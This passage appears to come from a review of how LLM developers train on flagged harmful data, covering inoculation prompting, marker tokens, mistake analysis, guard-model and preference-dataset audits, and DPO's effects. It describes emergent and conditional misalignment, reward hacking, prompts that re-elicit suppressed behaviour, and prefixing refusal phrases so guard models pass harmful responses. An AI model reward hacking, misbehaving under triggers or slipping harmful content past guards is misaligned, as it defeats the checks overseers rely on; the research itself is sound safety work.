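Grant and colleagues also measured how training pushed the model's activations along the direction associated with evil. Without a defence, training pushed them further toward evil. Inoculation reduced this push almost to zero, while steering reversed it. Inoculation still worked when the researchers removed the part of the gradient responsible for the push, so reducing the push can't fully explain how inoculation protects the model.

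If a model already misbehaves, it matters whether a method reverses the push toward harmful behavior or only weakens it. Grant and colleagues took a strongly evil model and continued training it on evil answers. Compared with unprotected training, steering lowered its score by 61 points and inoculation by 0.7. Inoculation did somewhat better with one fixed prompt than with a random choice from three, but it still lowered a moderately evil model's score by only about 5 points. An inoculated example is therefore closer to a deleted example than to a true negative one.

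Using one fixed prompt also involves a tradeoff. On sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, single prompts lowered the average score from 94.1 to 5.6, while sampling from three prompts lowered it only to 41.1. But the strongest settings in the evil experiment also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals, a harmless habit that Grant and colleagues had added to the same data. Inoculation can therefore prevent the model from learning some of the useful material that is the reason for keeping the examples.

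### How the behaviour comes back

An inoculated model has still trained on the harmful text, and a user may be able to elicit what it learned. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The model then gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". A model trained on secure code did not do so under the same prompts, so replacing the insecure code avoided a problem that remained after labelling it.

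The leaks can be hard to predict. Another dataset mixed 90 answers matching Hitler's biography with 3,000 harmless examples. GPT-4.1 trained on it without inoculation gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used a particular format. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" suppressed this in nine of ten runs, as long as the test had no system prompt. In those nine models, restoring the training prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised it to as much as 90% in some runs and had no effect in others. Even with "Never adopt any unexpected characters", the models called themselves Hitler at a substantial rate.

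A likely reason is that the model represents these prompts similarly to the inoculation prompt used in training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when their activations are closer to those of the inoculation prompt. Similarity in activations predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording. A developer who only blocks paraphrases of the inoculation prompt will therefore probably miss some triggers.

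Training prompts that give a harmless reason for the bad response can fail in the same way. Earlier work found no emergent misalignment when the training prompts requested insecure code for a class. Dubiński and colleagues also found none with standard questions, but when the questions had a similar educational framing, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o.

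The same problem can occur without an explicit label, because the subject or format of the harmful data can act as one. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. At 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard tests, but 25% of the time when prompted to answer in the form of a Python string.

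Training on the model's own bad responses can reduce the leaks. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers, then asked it unrelated questions under the exact training prompt. It gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had written the trivia answers itself and 21.6% if Qwen3-32B had written them. After training on its own answers, it no longer gave any misaligned answers under prompts that resembled or contradicted the training prompt. Using the model's own responses also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1, but not with Qwen3-32B.

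Inoculation also made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to comply with instructions to show the unwanted behaviour. One of the two became more willing to answer other harmful requests as well. The researchers suggest adding examples of refusals to counter this.

Despite these leaks, developers use the method on large models. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 describes using inoculation prompting in the company's "highest-risk settings" to manage reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Reward hacking was not significantly more common than in earlier models, except for a moderate rise in over-eager behaviour on computer-use tasks. Because Anthropic used several measures together, this result is weak evidence about the effect of inoculation alone. The misalignment that remains after inoculation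 tends to appear in particular contexts, and Anthropic considers its evidence against such misalignment somewhat weaker than its evidence against consistently dangerous goals.

### Labels that users cannot type

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic later used inoculation as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. Africa and Holmes try to stop the leak by replacing the English prompt with a new token.

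The researchers first freeze the model and train only the new token's vectors, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the bad trait. In the training tasks, the model names the trait, recognises it or chooses which of two answers shows more of it, so the token comes to represent the trait. They then fine-tune the model, using the token as the system prompt for every bad example. Half of the training pairs have good answers and no token. Before release, they delete the token's vectors so nothing a user types can produce the token.

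Africa and Holmes tested this on three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. After they trained Qwen on reckless advice about extreme sports, typing the English label produced misaligned answers 32% of the time if the model had been inoculated with that label, and 0.1% of the time if it had been inoculated with the new token. For sports and finance, none of the 21 typed prompts they tried raised the danger score much above the original model's. Some prompts brought the trait back for medical advice and artistic taste.

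The token hides the behaviour without removing it. An automated search for trigger text, with access to the weights, restored much of the bad behaviour in Gemma and some of it in OLMo, but not in Qwen. A special token also doesn't help if ordinary words have similar meanings. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that, after training under prompts with a quarantine token, misalignment rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when a test prompt mentioned quarantine, and to 0.43 when it mentioned simulation.

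The new token also failed to prevent harassment. With Wichers and colleagues' Reddit data, Qwen's harassment score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 24.7 after ordinary training, 18.2 with an English label and 20.2 with the new token. For OLMo, both labels raised the score from 8.8 to about 20.

Africa and Holmes compared this with GRAFT, which sends the updates from flagged examples into separate parameters and deletes those parameters before release. GRAFT lowered the harassment scores to 3.8 for Qwen and 4.5 for OLMo, so removing what the model had learned from toxic text worked much better than labelling the text. But every method destroyed the persuasiveness that the model should have learned from the data, so it's unclear from this experiment whether GRAFT loses more of the useful skill, as it did on several other tasks.

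### Refusals and hazardous answers to the same questions

Inoculation often relies on the model behaving well by default once the label is gone. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, teach that default directly. They put a marker token before the riskiest sentences in texts on hazardous biology, about 40% of the total, and continue pretraining on the marked text. They then fine-tune the model on the same hazardous questions with two kinds of answer, a refusal when the marker is absent, as it is in use, and the hazardous answer after the marker. Training never rewards the model for producing the marker, so the model doesn't learn to write its own label as Enkhbayar's model did.

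The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B on multiple-choice questions. The last column averages biology, virology and non-science subjects. RMU, like NPO, is an unlearning method.

| Training | Hazardous questions answered correctly | Ordinary questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Refusals only | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| Refusals and marked hazardous answers | 17.9% | 74.2% |
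| DPO, with refusals chosen | 37.5% | 44.9% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| NPO | 44.8% | 50.3% |

Training on refusals alone was safest, but the model lost much of its usefulness. Adding the hazardous answers restored most of that usefulness. This is unusually direct evidence for keeping harmful text, because both models trained on the same refusals and the same harmless data. Results for refusals alone varied widely between runs, but the pattern was the same in all five models that Lee and colleagues tested.

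When the model wrote its own answers, training with the marker cut refusals of ordinary virology questions from 48.2% to 30.1%. Refusals of hazardous questions also fell, from 94.7% to 87.9%, and the share of responses with usable hazardous detail rose from 3.5% to 6.9%. The model therefore refused more selectively but was somewhat less safe. These figures come from one run per method.

Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more selectively when it has knowledge of the material it refuses. To test this, they varied the share of marked answers that were correct from 30% to 100%. Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge under the marker tended to refuse more selectively (correlation 0.54). This moderately supports their argument, and it means the benefit depends on the model keeping the hazardous knowledge.

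Typing the marker didn't help users get hazardous answers, and it slightly increased refusals. But the method assumes that the developer keeps the weights private and controls which tokens enter the model. It offers no protection if the weights are public.

### Training on the explanation

The harmful text can also go into the prompt, with only a judgement about it as the positive target. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) call this mistake analysis in *Gaining Wisdom from Setbacks*. They prompt a model to give harmful answers, tell it that the answers may be harmful and ask it to explain why. They then fine-tune the model to produce this explanation from a prompt that contains the question and the harmful answer but no hint that anything is wrong. The model also trains on safe answers to the same questions and on ordinary helpful examples. When the model is in use, the prompt includes a reminder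 to give a harmless answer.

For the Facebook question, the prompt would contain the five reset steps and a request for a critique. The target would be an explanation that entering someone's account without permission invades their privacy. Training never raises the probability of the steps themselves.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B with 10,260 harmful questions from PKU-SafeRLHF and 52,000 ordinary instructions. GPT-4 judged the answers to 1,523 other harmful questions, with human checks.

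| Training | Harmless answers |
|---|---|
| None | 52.5% |
| SFT on safe and helpful answers | 63.0% |
| Chain of Hindsight, best version | 65.7% |
| Mistake analysis, explanations written without a hint | 63.3% |
| Mistake analysis, harmful answers from the dataset | 71.0% |
| Mistake analysis, Alpaca's own harmful answers | 72.4% |
| Mistake analysis, Alpaca's answers explained by GPT-3.5 | 74.1% |

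Chain of Hindsight trains on sequences of better and worse responses together with feedback on them. It did only slightly better than SFT, while mistake analysis gained more than 9 points. In the fourth row, where Alpaca had no hint that the answers were harmful, it wrote poor explanations and sometimes called a harmful answer correct. Training on those explanations barely improved on SFT, even though the prompts contained the same harmful text. The benefit therefore came from the quality of the judgement, and exposure to harmful text contributed little.

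But the hint has to be removed before fine-tuning. When Chen and colleagues left it in the training prompt, the rate of harmless answers fell from 71.0% to 67.4%. They think the hint let the model learn a shortcut instead of evaluating the answer independently.

Mistake analysis also raised the model's accuracy at classifying responses as harmful or harmless from 54.5% to 72.6%, while SFT raised it only to 54.9%. The model's helpfulness scores did not fall, though the experiment didn't directly test whether it refused more harmless requests.

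### What makes a label work

| Method | Label during use | Good answers in the training data | Text that training makes more probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning-framed code | The model writes it | Clean code for other tasks | The warning and the harmful code |
| Inoculation prompting | Absent, but users can type it | Not required | The harmful response |
| Neologism label | Removed from the vocabulary | Half of the training pairs | Harmful and good responses |
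| Token inoculation | Absent | Refusals of the same questions | The hazardous answer and the refusal |
| Mistake analysis | None needed | Safe answers to the same questions | The explanation and the safe answer |

A label can work only if it is absent when people use the model, a condition Enkhbayar's warnings did not meet. Even when the label is absent, similar prompts can have the same effect as the label, and an irrelevant label gives little protection.

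Safe answers to the same prompts matter most when the model already behaves poorly. Inoculation keeps a well-behaved model roughly as it was, but it barely improved Grant and colleagues' evil model. Pairing each harmful question with a refusal teaches the model to refuse when the label is missing. The developer could also train on the refusals alone, so a fair test compares the paired method with that simpler one, as Lee and colleagues did.

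Which tokens the loss includes determines how much harmful text can leak into the model's ordinary output. When harmful text is kept under a label, the loss includes it, so the model is trained to produce it. Mistake analysis supplies the harmful text only as input, as does the pretraining method of Wang, Finlayson and colleagues.

These experiments differ in models, data and kinds of harm, so we can't tell from them how much each condition contributes. A better test would use the same flagged responses and warning throughout. It would put the warning in the response in some runs and in the prompt in others, each with and without safe answers to the same questions. A final version would move the harmful response into the prompt and train only on a critique of it.

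## Audits of harm classifiers and safety preference datasets

Most of the experiments so far treated the flags as correct, but flags are often wrong, and the errors are more common in some kinds of text than others.

### Identity terms and dialect

Toxicity classifiers tend to give high scores to words that often appear in abuse, including the names of the groups it targets. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 and scored its output with Perspective API. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all outputs but in 4.1% of those with a toxicity score above 0.5. They then retrained the model without documents that scored above 0.05. It produced far less toxic text, but "gay" now appeared in 30.2% of the outputs that still scored above 0.5. One of the researchers read 50 flagged outputs and judged 32% to be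 false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear, which is only a rough estimate because it rests on one reader and a small sample.

False positives make up a larger share of flagged text as real abuse becomes rarer, because the classifier still makes mistakes on harmless text. Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate outputs that scored above 0.75, where the score is meant to be the probability that a text is toxic. For the most heavily detoxified models, most of these outputs were false positives. This is a problem for developers who collect on-policy negatives from a model that is already fairly safe.

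Dialect causes similar errors. Perspective API gave a toxicity score above 0.5 to 27.9% of tweets in African-American English and 15.4% of tweets in a dialect associated with white Americans. The tweets may have differed in content as well as dialect, so Welbl and colleagues also used them as prompts and had people rate the model's continuations. By the API's scores, 72% of the African-American English prompts led to at least one toxic continuation, compared with 59% of the others. The human raters found almost no difference in average toxicity (0.11 and 0.10), but they rated only 100 continuations per dialect.

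These figures describe Perspective API as it was in 2021. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied several pretraining filters to web pages collected in August 2024 and counted the mentions of identifiable people that each filter removed. A word list used to clean C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A classifier used for Dolma, another public corpus, removed 0.9% and 0.3%, respectively. Some of the gap between women and men reflects real differences in content, since the most commonly removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor. But some matches were absurd, such as the phrase "married to", which was one of the five most frequent matches from a list of hate terms.

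The classifiers also differed in which sentences they flagged. A second classifier, profanity-check, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. A developer's choice of classifier therefore partly determines which kind of harm is removed.

### Guard models

Developers now often judge a model's responses with guard models, which are usually language models fine-tuned to classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) compares seven guard models on four sets of responses. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful responses caught, and has a maximum of 100.

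| Guard model | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | HarmBench | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 70.5 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| GLiGuard 0.3B | 84.5 | 81.1 | 91.0 | 74.3 | 82.7 |
| WildGuard 7B | 64.2 | 84.4 | 86.3 | 94.7 | 82.4 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 57.6 | 78.5 | 81.4 | 86.2 | 75.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 42.5 | 68.6 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 70.8 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 63.3 | 79.5 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 69.3 |
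| ShieldGemma 27B | 52.6 | 67.6 | 62.9 | 83.0 | 66.5 |

A guard's average score is a poor predictor of its score on a particular dataset. GLiGuard was trained on WildGuard's training data, yet it scores 20 points higher than WildGuard on PKU-SafeRLHF and 20 points lower on XSTest. The largest guard here has the lowest average, so larger guards aren't reliably better.

Sensitive words in harmless contexts still cause false positives. Among GLiGuard's errors on prompts, Zaratiana and colleagues found "Her email inbox." flagged as a privacy violation and a question about charging for a newsletter flagged as a crime. Quoted or reported harm is harder to judge, even for people. Welbl and colleagues' raters were unsure whether a text is toxic if it quotes abuse to disagree with it or reports neutrally on war. Their agreement was only fair, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

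Guard models also make the opposite mistake, passing harmful responses that contain a refusal. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traced this to the guards' training data. In WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled harmless. A guard can therefore do well in training by treating refusal phrases as proof of safety.

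To test this, Feng and colleagues added a refusal, such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request", to the start of 282 harmful responses, leaving the harmful content unchanged. WildGuard had classified 67.4% of the original responses as harmful. For 37.7% of the 282, at least one of three refusals changed its verdict from harmful to harmless. Sentences unrelated to refusal, such as one about the capital of France, did so for only 0.7%. More complete refusals had a larger effect. "I cannot" changed the verdict for 4.6% of the responses, and "I cannot fulfill your request" changed it for 21.4%.

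Two guards were hardly affected. Both were trained on Aegis 2.0, a more varied dataset whose safe responses include explanations of harm and offers of other help as well as refusals. In seven other guards, Feng and colleagues lowered the average rate of changed verdicts from 16.4% to 3.4% by suppressing a small number of internal components.

This matters for fine-tuning data because models do produce such responses. An answer that apologises and then gives the five steps for resetting an ex-boyfriend's password could pass the guard and remain a positive target, which would teach the model to apologise and comply.

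### Benchmarks with disputed labels

Some apparent errors by guard models are errors in the benchmark. In the datasets Zaratiana and colleagues examined, "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?" was labeled safe, and "Yes, that is the one." was labeled unsafe. The annotators had seen the longer conversation the second line came from, but the guard model was given only the line itself.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI on its prompt guard, reviews 1,420 cases in which the guard disagreed with English benchmarks. The company judged the benchmark label wrong for 77% of the harmful prompts that the guard had apparently missed, but for only 3% of the harmless prompts it had apparently flagged by mistake. One supposedly harmful prompt asked for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". Correcting the labels cut the smaller model's measured miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and its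 false positive rate from 4.3% to 3.2%.

The company judged these cases by the same written rules it had used to train the guard, so some of the 77% may reflect a difference in policy. The 3% figure is easier to believe, because it means the company accepted nearly all of the false positives as its own model's errors.

False positive rates also vary widely by language. In the company's multilingual test, the smaller guard flagged 16.2% of harmless prompts in European and Semitic languages, 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages and 68.5% in Indic languages. A developer who used this guard's flags to choose negatives in Hindi would mostly penalise harmless conversation unless harmful prompts were very common.

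### What "chosen" and "rejected" mean

Preference datasets can mislead developers even when annotators follow their instructions exactly. Kumar and colleagues, who developed the staged ordering of pairs described earlier, first had GPT-4o-mini classify every response in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. The model labeled 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF as safe.

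The two datasets fail for different reasons. PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators marked the safer of two responses, and both could be harmful. In HH-RLHF, a rejected response is often just the less helpful one. In one example, the user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The rejected response is a refusal, and the chosen one is "Sure, what's your question?"

Kumar and colleagues kept 11.8% of the 92,840 pairs. Each pair they kept had a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. The contents of the other pairs can be calculated from their published totals.

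| Chosen response | Rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Truly reversed pairs, in which the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one safe, are rare in both datasets. The main problem is that most pairs don't contrast a safe response with a harmful one at all. DPO on most PKU-SafeRLHF pairs teaches a model to prefer one harmful answer to another. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, pairs of two compliant answers or two refusals lowered refusal rates. (Many of the safe pairs in HH-RLHF may answer harmless requests, where there was nothing to refuse.)

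The damage depends on how a developer uses the data. SFT on PKU-SafeRLHF's chosen responses would train a model mostly on harmful answers. Penalising HH-RLHF's rejected responses without pairing them with the chosen ones would mostly suppress harmless responses.

GPT-4o-mini is also a classifier, so the audit contains errors. Kumar and colleagues checked it against two human annotators on 100 responses it had labelled safe and 100 it had labelled unsafe. It agreed with the humans on 93% of them. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, it had called a harmful response safe. If it made the same kind of error in the audit, more than 82.2% of PKU-SafeRLHF's chosen responses were harmful, and some of the "safe" responses in the cleaned dataset are harmful. But the 200 responses came from models that the researchers had trained or used as baselines, so GPT-4o-mini may be more or less accurate on the two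 datasets.

### When harmful responses are rare

Even a classifier with a low false positive rate can produce mostly false flags. If 2% of 100,000 responses are harmful, a classifier that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 3% of the rest will produce 1,800 correct flags and 2,940 false ones. Those rates are close to HaloGuard's results on English prompts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
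|---|---|---|
| Harmful (2,000) | 1,800 | 200 |
| Harmless (98,000) | 2,940 | 95,060 |

Deleting the 4,740 flagged responses removes 2,940 harmless examples, or 3% of the harmless data, a loss the developer would probably never notice. Using the flagged responses as negatives trains the model against all of them, including the 62% that are harmless. Either way, the 200 harmful responses that the classifier missed stay in the data as positive targets.

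If p is the share of responses that are harmful, r the share of those that the classifier catches and f its false positive rate, then the harmless share of the flagged responses is

f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + rp)

The share of flagged responses that are harmless depends heavily on p, the share of all responses that are harmful. If 20% of the responses were harmful, as they might be in a dataset built from red-teaming, only 12% of the flagged ones would be harmless. If 0.2% were harmful, 94% of the flagged ones would be harmless. When a developer repeatedly generates responses, flags them and trains against the flagged ones, p will fall as the model improves, and a larger share of the flagged responses will be harmless unless the classifier improves too.

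A catch rate of 90% is also optimistic for responses. Feng and colleagues report catch rates of 65% to 76% for five guards on the harmful responses in WildGuard's test set. At 70%, the classifier would miss 600 harmful responses, and 68% of its flags would be false. Avoiding false positives helps more than catching more harm. The false positive rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.1% to bring the harmless share of the negatives down to 5%, with p at 2% and r at 90%.

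Harmless responses that are flagged as harmful disproportionately contain certain dialects, identity terms and discussion of sensitive subjects. Penalizing these responses could therefore teach the model to avoid those subjects, and pairing the responses with refusals could teach it to refuse people who ask about those subjects.

### Models trained on wrong labels

The clearest evidence of this kind of harm to a trained model comes from filtering. Welbl and colleagues' original model predicted text about male and female actors equally well. After they filtered the training data, it became worse at predicting both, especially text about female actors. Its predictions also worsened more for text about ethnic minorities than for text about white Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in the comparison dialect. Welbl and colleagues note that Xu and colleagues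 had reported a similar effect on African-American English in 2021. The strictest filter removed 78% of the documents, far more than deleting a few flagged responses would remove. Deletion alone caused these losses, and penalizing the same text could well make them worse.

*SAFER* tested how wrong labels in preference data affect reward models, but did not test chat models. It used internal features of a reward model to score about 102,000 pairs by how strongly they favoured safety. Reversing the labels of a small number of the highest-scoring pairs made new reward models much worse at judging safety but barely changed their scores for ordinary chat, so a developer who tested only chat quality would miss the damage. Because the reversed pairs were chosen deliberately, the same number of accidental errors would probably do less harm. Removing the lowest-scoring pairs improved the safety scores.

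A second training run by Kumar and colleagues offers indirect evidence about DPO. They built 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails using its human safety labels, without running their GPT-4o-mini filter. The table compares the results of standard DPO on these pairs and on their cleaned dataset, which is about a quarter of the size. It gives the percentage of harmful responses, averaged over three test sets, from one run each.

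| Model | Cleaned pairs | BeaverTails pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 23.6% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.9% | 58.5% |

After training, the models ranked only 61–63% of unseen BeaverTails pairs correctly, compared with 87–90% for the cleaned pairs. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the BeaverTails labels are noisier. That is plausible, but a lack of variety may also explain part of the gap, since the BeaverTails pairs cover only 4,617 prompts, with about ten pairs for each.

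None of these experiments compares deletion with negative training at a known rate of labelling errors. The arithmetic is strong reason to expect that these errors harm negative training more, but nobody has yet measured how much more.

### Allowing for errors in the loss

One remedy is to build the chance of a wrong label into DPO. The version that Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, describe assumes that each pair has its labels reversed with probability ε, which must be below 0.5. The loss is a weighted average of the DPO loss for the pair as labelled and the DPO loss for the pair reversed:

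L = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

where m is the DPO margin. This changes the weight on the push that separates the two responses from βσ(−m) to

β(σ(−m) − ε)

With ε at 0.1, the push starts at 80% of its normal strength. It falls to zero when m reaches log((1 − ε)/ε), or about 2.2, and reverses if m grows further. With β at 0.1, training therefore stops widening the gap between the log-probabilities once the gap has grown by about 22, whereas standard DPO keeps widening it.

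The modified loss limits how much a mislabelled pair can change the model, but doesn't identify which pairs are wrong. If a mislabelled pair conflicts with most of the others, training on the others will tend to make its margin negative, and DPO gives the most weight to pairs with negative margins. At a margin of −3, standard DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.95β, and the modified loss still gives it 0.85β.

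The method also fails when most of the labels are wrong. If the developer in the earlier example paired every flagged response with a refusal, 62% of the pairs would teach the model to refuse when it should answer. Setting ε to the true error rate of 0.62 would make the loss push the model toward the flagged responses, including the 1,800 harmful ones.

Deng and colleagues address the first weakness by estimating a separate confidence for each pair. Linear classifiers read the model's internal activations at the end of each response and together produce a safety score R. The confidence that the pair has the right order is

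γ = e^(αR(y⁺)) / (e^(αR(y⁺)) + e^(αR(y⁻)))

where α is a constant. It follows that ε should be 1 − γ, so that a doubtful pair has less effect. (The paper sets ε equal to γ, which looks like a slip, since it would weaken the pairs that are most likely to be right.)

For Llama-2-7B, the average rate of harmful responses was 25.7% after standard DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF. It was 22.8% after DPO on new pairs generated by the model and ranked by the safety score, and 21.4% with confidence weighting added, so most of the improvement came from the new pairs. The safety score was also learned from PKU-SafeRLHF's rankings, so it may reproduce their errors.

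### Thresholds, second opinions and human checks

A developer can also set a stricter standard for penalising a response than for deleting it. Suppose a dataset has 2,000 harmful responses and 98,000 harmless ones, and a higher threshold lowers the classifier's catch rate from 90% to 45% and its false positive rate from 3% to 0.1%. The higher threshold would select 900 harmful responses and 98 harmless ones as negatives, so about 10% of the penalised responses would be harmless. The developer could delete the other 3,742 responses that the lower threshold flagged, since wrongly deleting a harmless response does little damage.

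This works only if high scores are reliable on the developer's own data. They may not be, since Welbl and colleagues found false positives at scores above 0.75. A threshold can also be far too low for deciding what to penalize, as in Korbak and colleagues' unlikelihood training. Welbl and colleagues note that a suitable Perspective API threshold for content moderation is 0.7 to 0.9.

A second classifier helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the original example, a second classifier with the same error rates but independent errors would confirm 1,620 of the harmful responses and only 88 of the harmless ones, so 5% of the remaining negatives would be harmless. If it repeated half of the first classifier's false positives, 48% would be harmless. Classifiers trained on the same data, or that react to the same words, are probably closer to the second case.

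Guards disagree often enough that their disagreements can help find doubtful cases. Deng and colleagues had two guards, Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge, assess the same model's answers. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard 2 flagged 28.0% of the answers and MD-Judge 9.7%; on another, the figures were 27.3% and 42.7%. Neither guard is consistently stricter than the other, so adjusting a threshold wouldn't make them agree.

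People can check the remaining negatives, especially if the developer doesn't need many. An and colleagues' method worked well with only 500 harmful responses. To confirm that many, a reviewer would have to read about 1,300 flagged responses at the original threshold, or about 550 at the stricter one. The work is unpleasant, and 62% of Welbl and colleagues' annotators said that rating toxic text affected their well-being more than similar tasks without it.

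Reviewing flagged responses won't find the 200 harmful ones that the classifier missed. About one in 476 unflagged responses is harmful, so someone who read 500 at random would expect to find one. Running a guard model trained on different data over the unflagged responses would take less work, and the developer could safely delete whatever it flagged.

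## What a model still knows after negative training

Using a harmful response as a negative can cause problems even if it was flagged correctly. To make the response less probable than similar text, a model has to store information that distinguishes it, and that information might appear in the model's output under a different prompt. The model may also have already learned the harmful content in pretraining, in which case penalising one example could hide the knowledge without removing it.

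### Passwords that appeared only as negatives

Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested whether a model can learn a text that appears in its training only as a negative example. The motivating case was a model that exploits a bug in its developer's code. If the developer penalises the exploit, the model might memorise the bug to avoid it, then write it into code elsewhere.

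In the experiment, passwords took the place of bugs. Each was a string of 16 tokens drawn at random from a set of 26, so a model that has memorised nothing gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 26, or 3.8%. Roger used 2,560 passwords as negatives, repeated each one 60 times, and trained Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, in three phases:

1. The model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular", until it did as well as possible without memorising any.
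2. DPO used a random password as the chosen response and one of the 2,560 as the rejected one, again after "regular". Roger froze the second half of the network, so that any memory of the passwords had to form in the early layers, where other prompts could reach it.
3. Both kinds of training continued, and the model also learned to write 95% of the negative passwords after the word "reverse".

The remaining 5%, or 128 passwords, were never positive targets under any prompt. Roger measured how probable they became after "reverse". At the best moment in phase 3, the correct tokens averaged a probability of about 4.3%, which is 13% higher than the 3.8% expected by chance. The effect was consistent across eight runs. Picking the best moment biases the figure upward, so Roger measured random passwords the same way as a control, and they stayed slightly below chance.

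Roger calls the effect small, and the 13% figure, which is an average over tokens, may make it look larger than it is. A whole password became about seven times as probable as chance, but chance is 1 in 26¹⁶, so the model would practically never write one out in full. The rise was also temporary, and it depended on the two prefixes and the frozen layers. It occurred only in some Pythia models, and only when passwords used purely as negatives made up less than 25% of the total. In ordinary preference training, that share is 100%, because a developer never uses the flagged responses as positive targets.

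One reader of *LLMs sometimes generate purely negatively reinforced text*, Roger's blog post about the experiment, commented that the training that made the 95% more probable had apparently made the other 5% more probable too. The reader compared this with earlier work in which models trained to use some documents began to use others as well, and Roger accepted the comparison. On this reading, DPO stored the passwords, but phase 3 was needed to elicit them. When another reader asked about the mechanism, Roger said he would not bet on the simple circuit sketched in the paper, which would have recovered all the passwords perfectly. He suggested that the result might just be "leakage" from the passwords the model had learned to write.

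A third reader thought the experiment showed more generally that a penalty teaches a model "these are the things to avoid saying", which could make the whole group easier to call up later. The worry is reasonable, but the password task forces memorisation in a way that safety data usually do not. A negative password looks exactly like a random one, so the model can tell them apart only by memorising them. With safety data, a model can tell password-reset steps from a refusal by the first few words, so it can reduce the DPO loss without storing any of the steps.

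When a model does memorise a negative example, someone can recover the text without making the model write it. Roger points out that a user who can see the model's probabilities could look for tokens that the penalty has made abnormally improbable.

A developer can limit the model's exposure to the text by using it to train a separate reward model. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with direct preference learning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Examples used only to train the reward model were unlikely to reappear in the final model's output, because reinforcement learning uses the prompts but not the stored responses. Direct preference learning (with IPO rather than DPO) made the model more likely to reproduce its training data. But Pappu and colleagues designed their tests around positively labelled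 examples, so the results provide little evidence about how well a model remembers rejected ones.

### Toxicity that DPO leaves in place

Roger's passwords were new to the model, but most harmful text in a fine-tuning set resembles text from the model's pretraining data. For that text, the concern is the knowledge from pretraining that negative training fails to remove.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked inside GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters, before and after DPO. Each layer of such a model contains a block of neurons that reads the model's internal state x and adds

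Σ σ(k · x) v

to it, summed over the neurons. Here σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The key vector k determines when a neuron activates, and the value vector v is what it then contributes. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments, then searched for the value vectors that pointed most nearly in the probe's direction. Many of these made swear words and insults more probable.

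Lee and colleagues then ran DPO on pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But the toxic value vectors had hardly changed, and neither had any other parameter. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to an offset that moved the internal state away from the region where the toxic neurons activate. When the researchers enlarged the key vectors of just seven of those neurons, making the neurons activate more readily, the score returned to 0.458. This required no new toxic text, because the model had never lost the ability to produce it.

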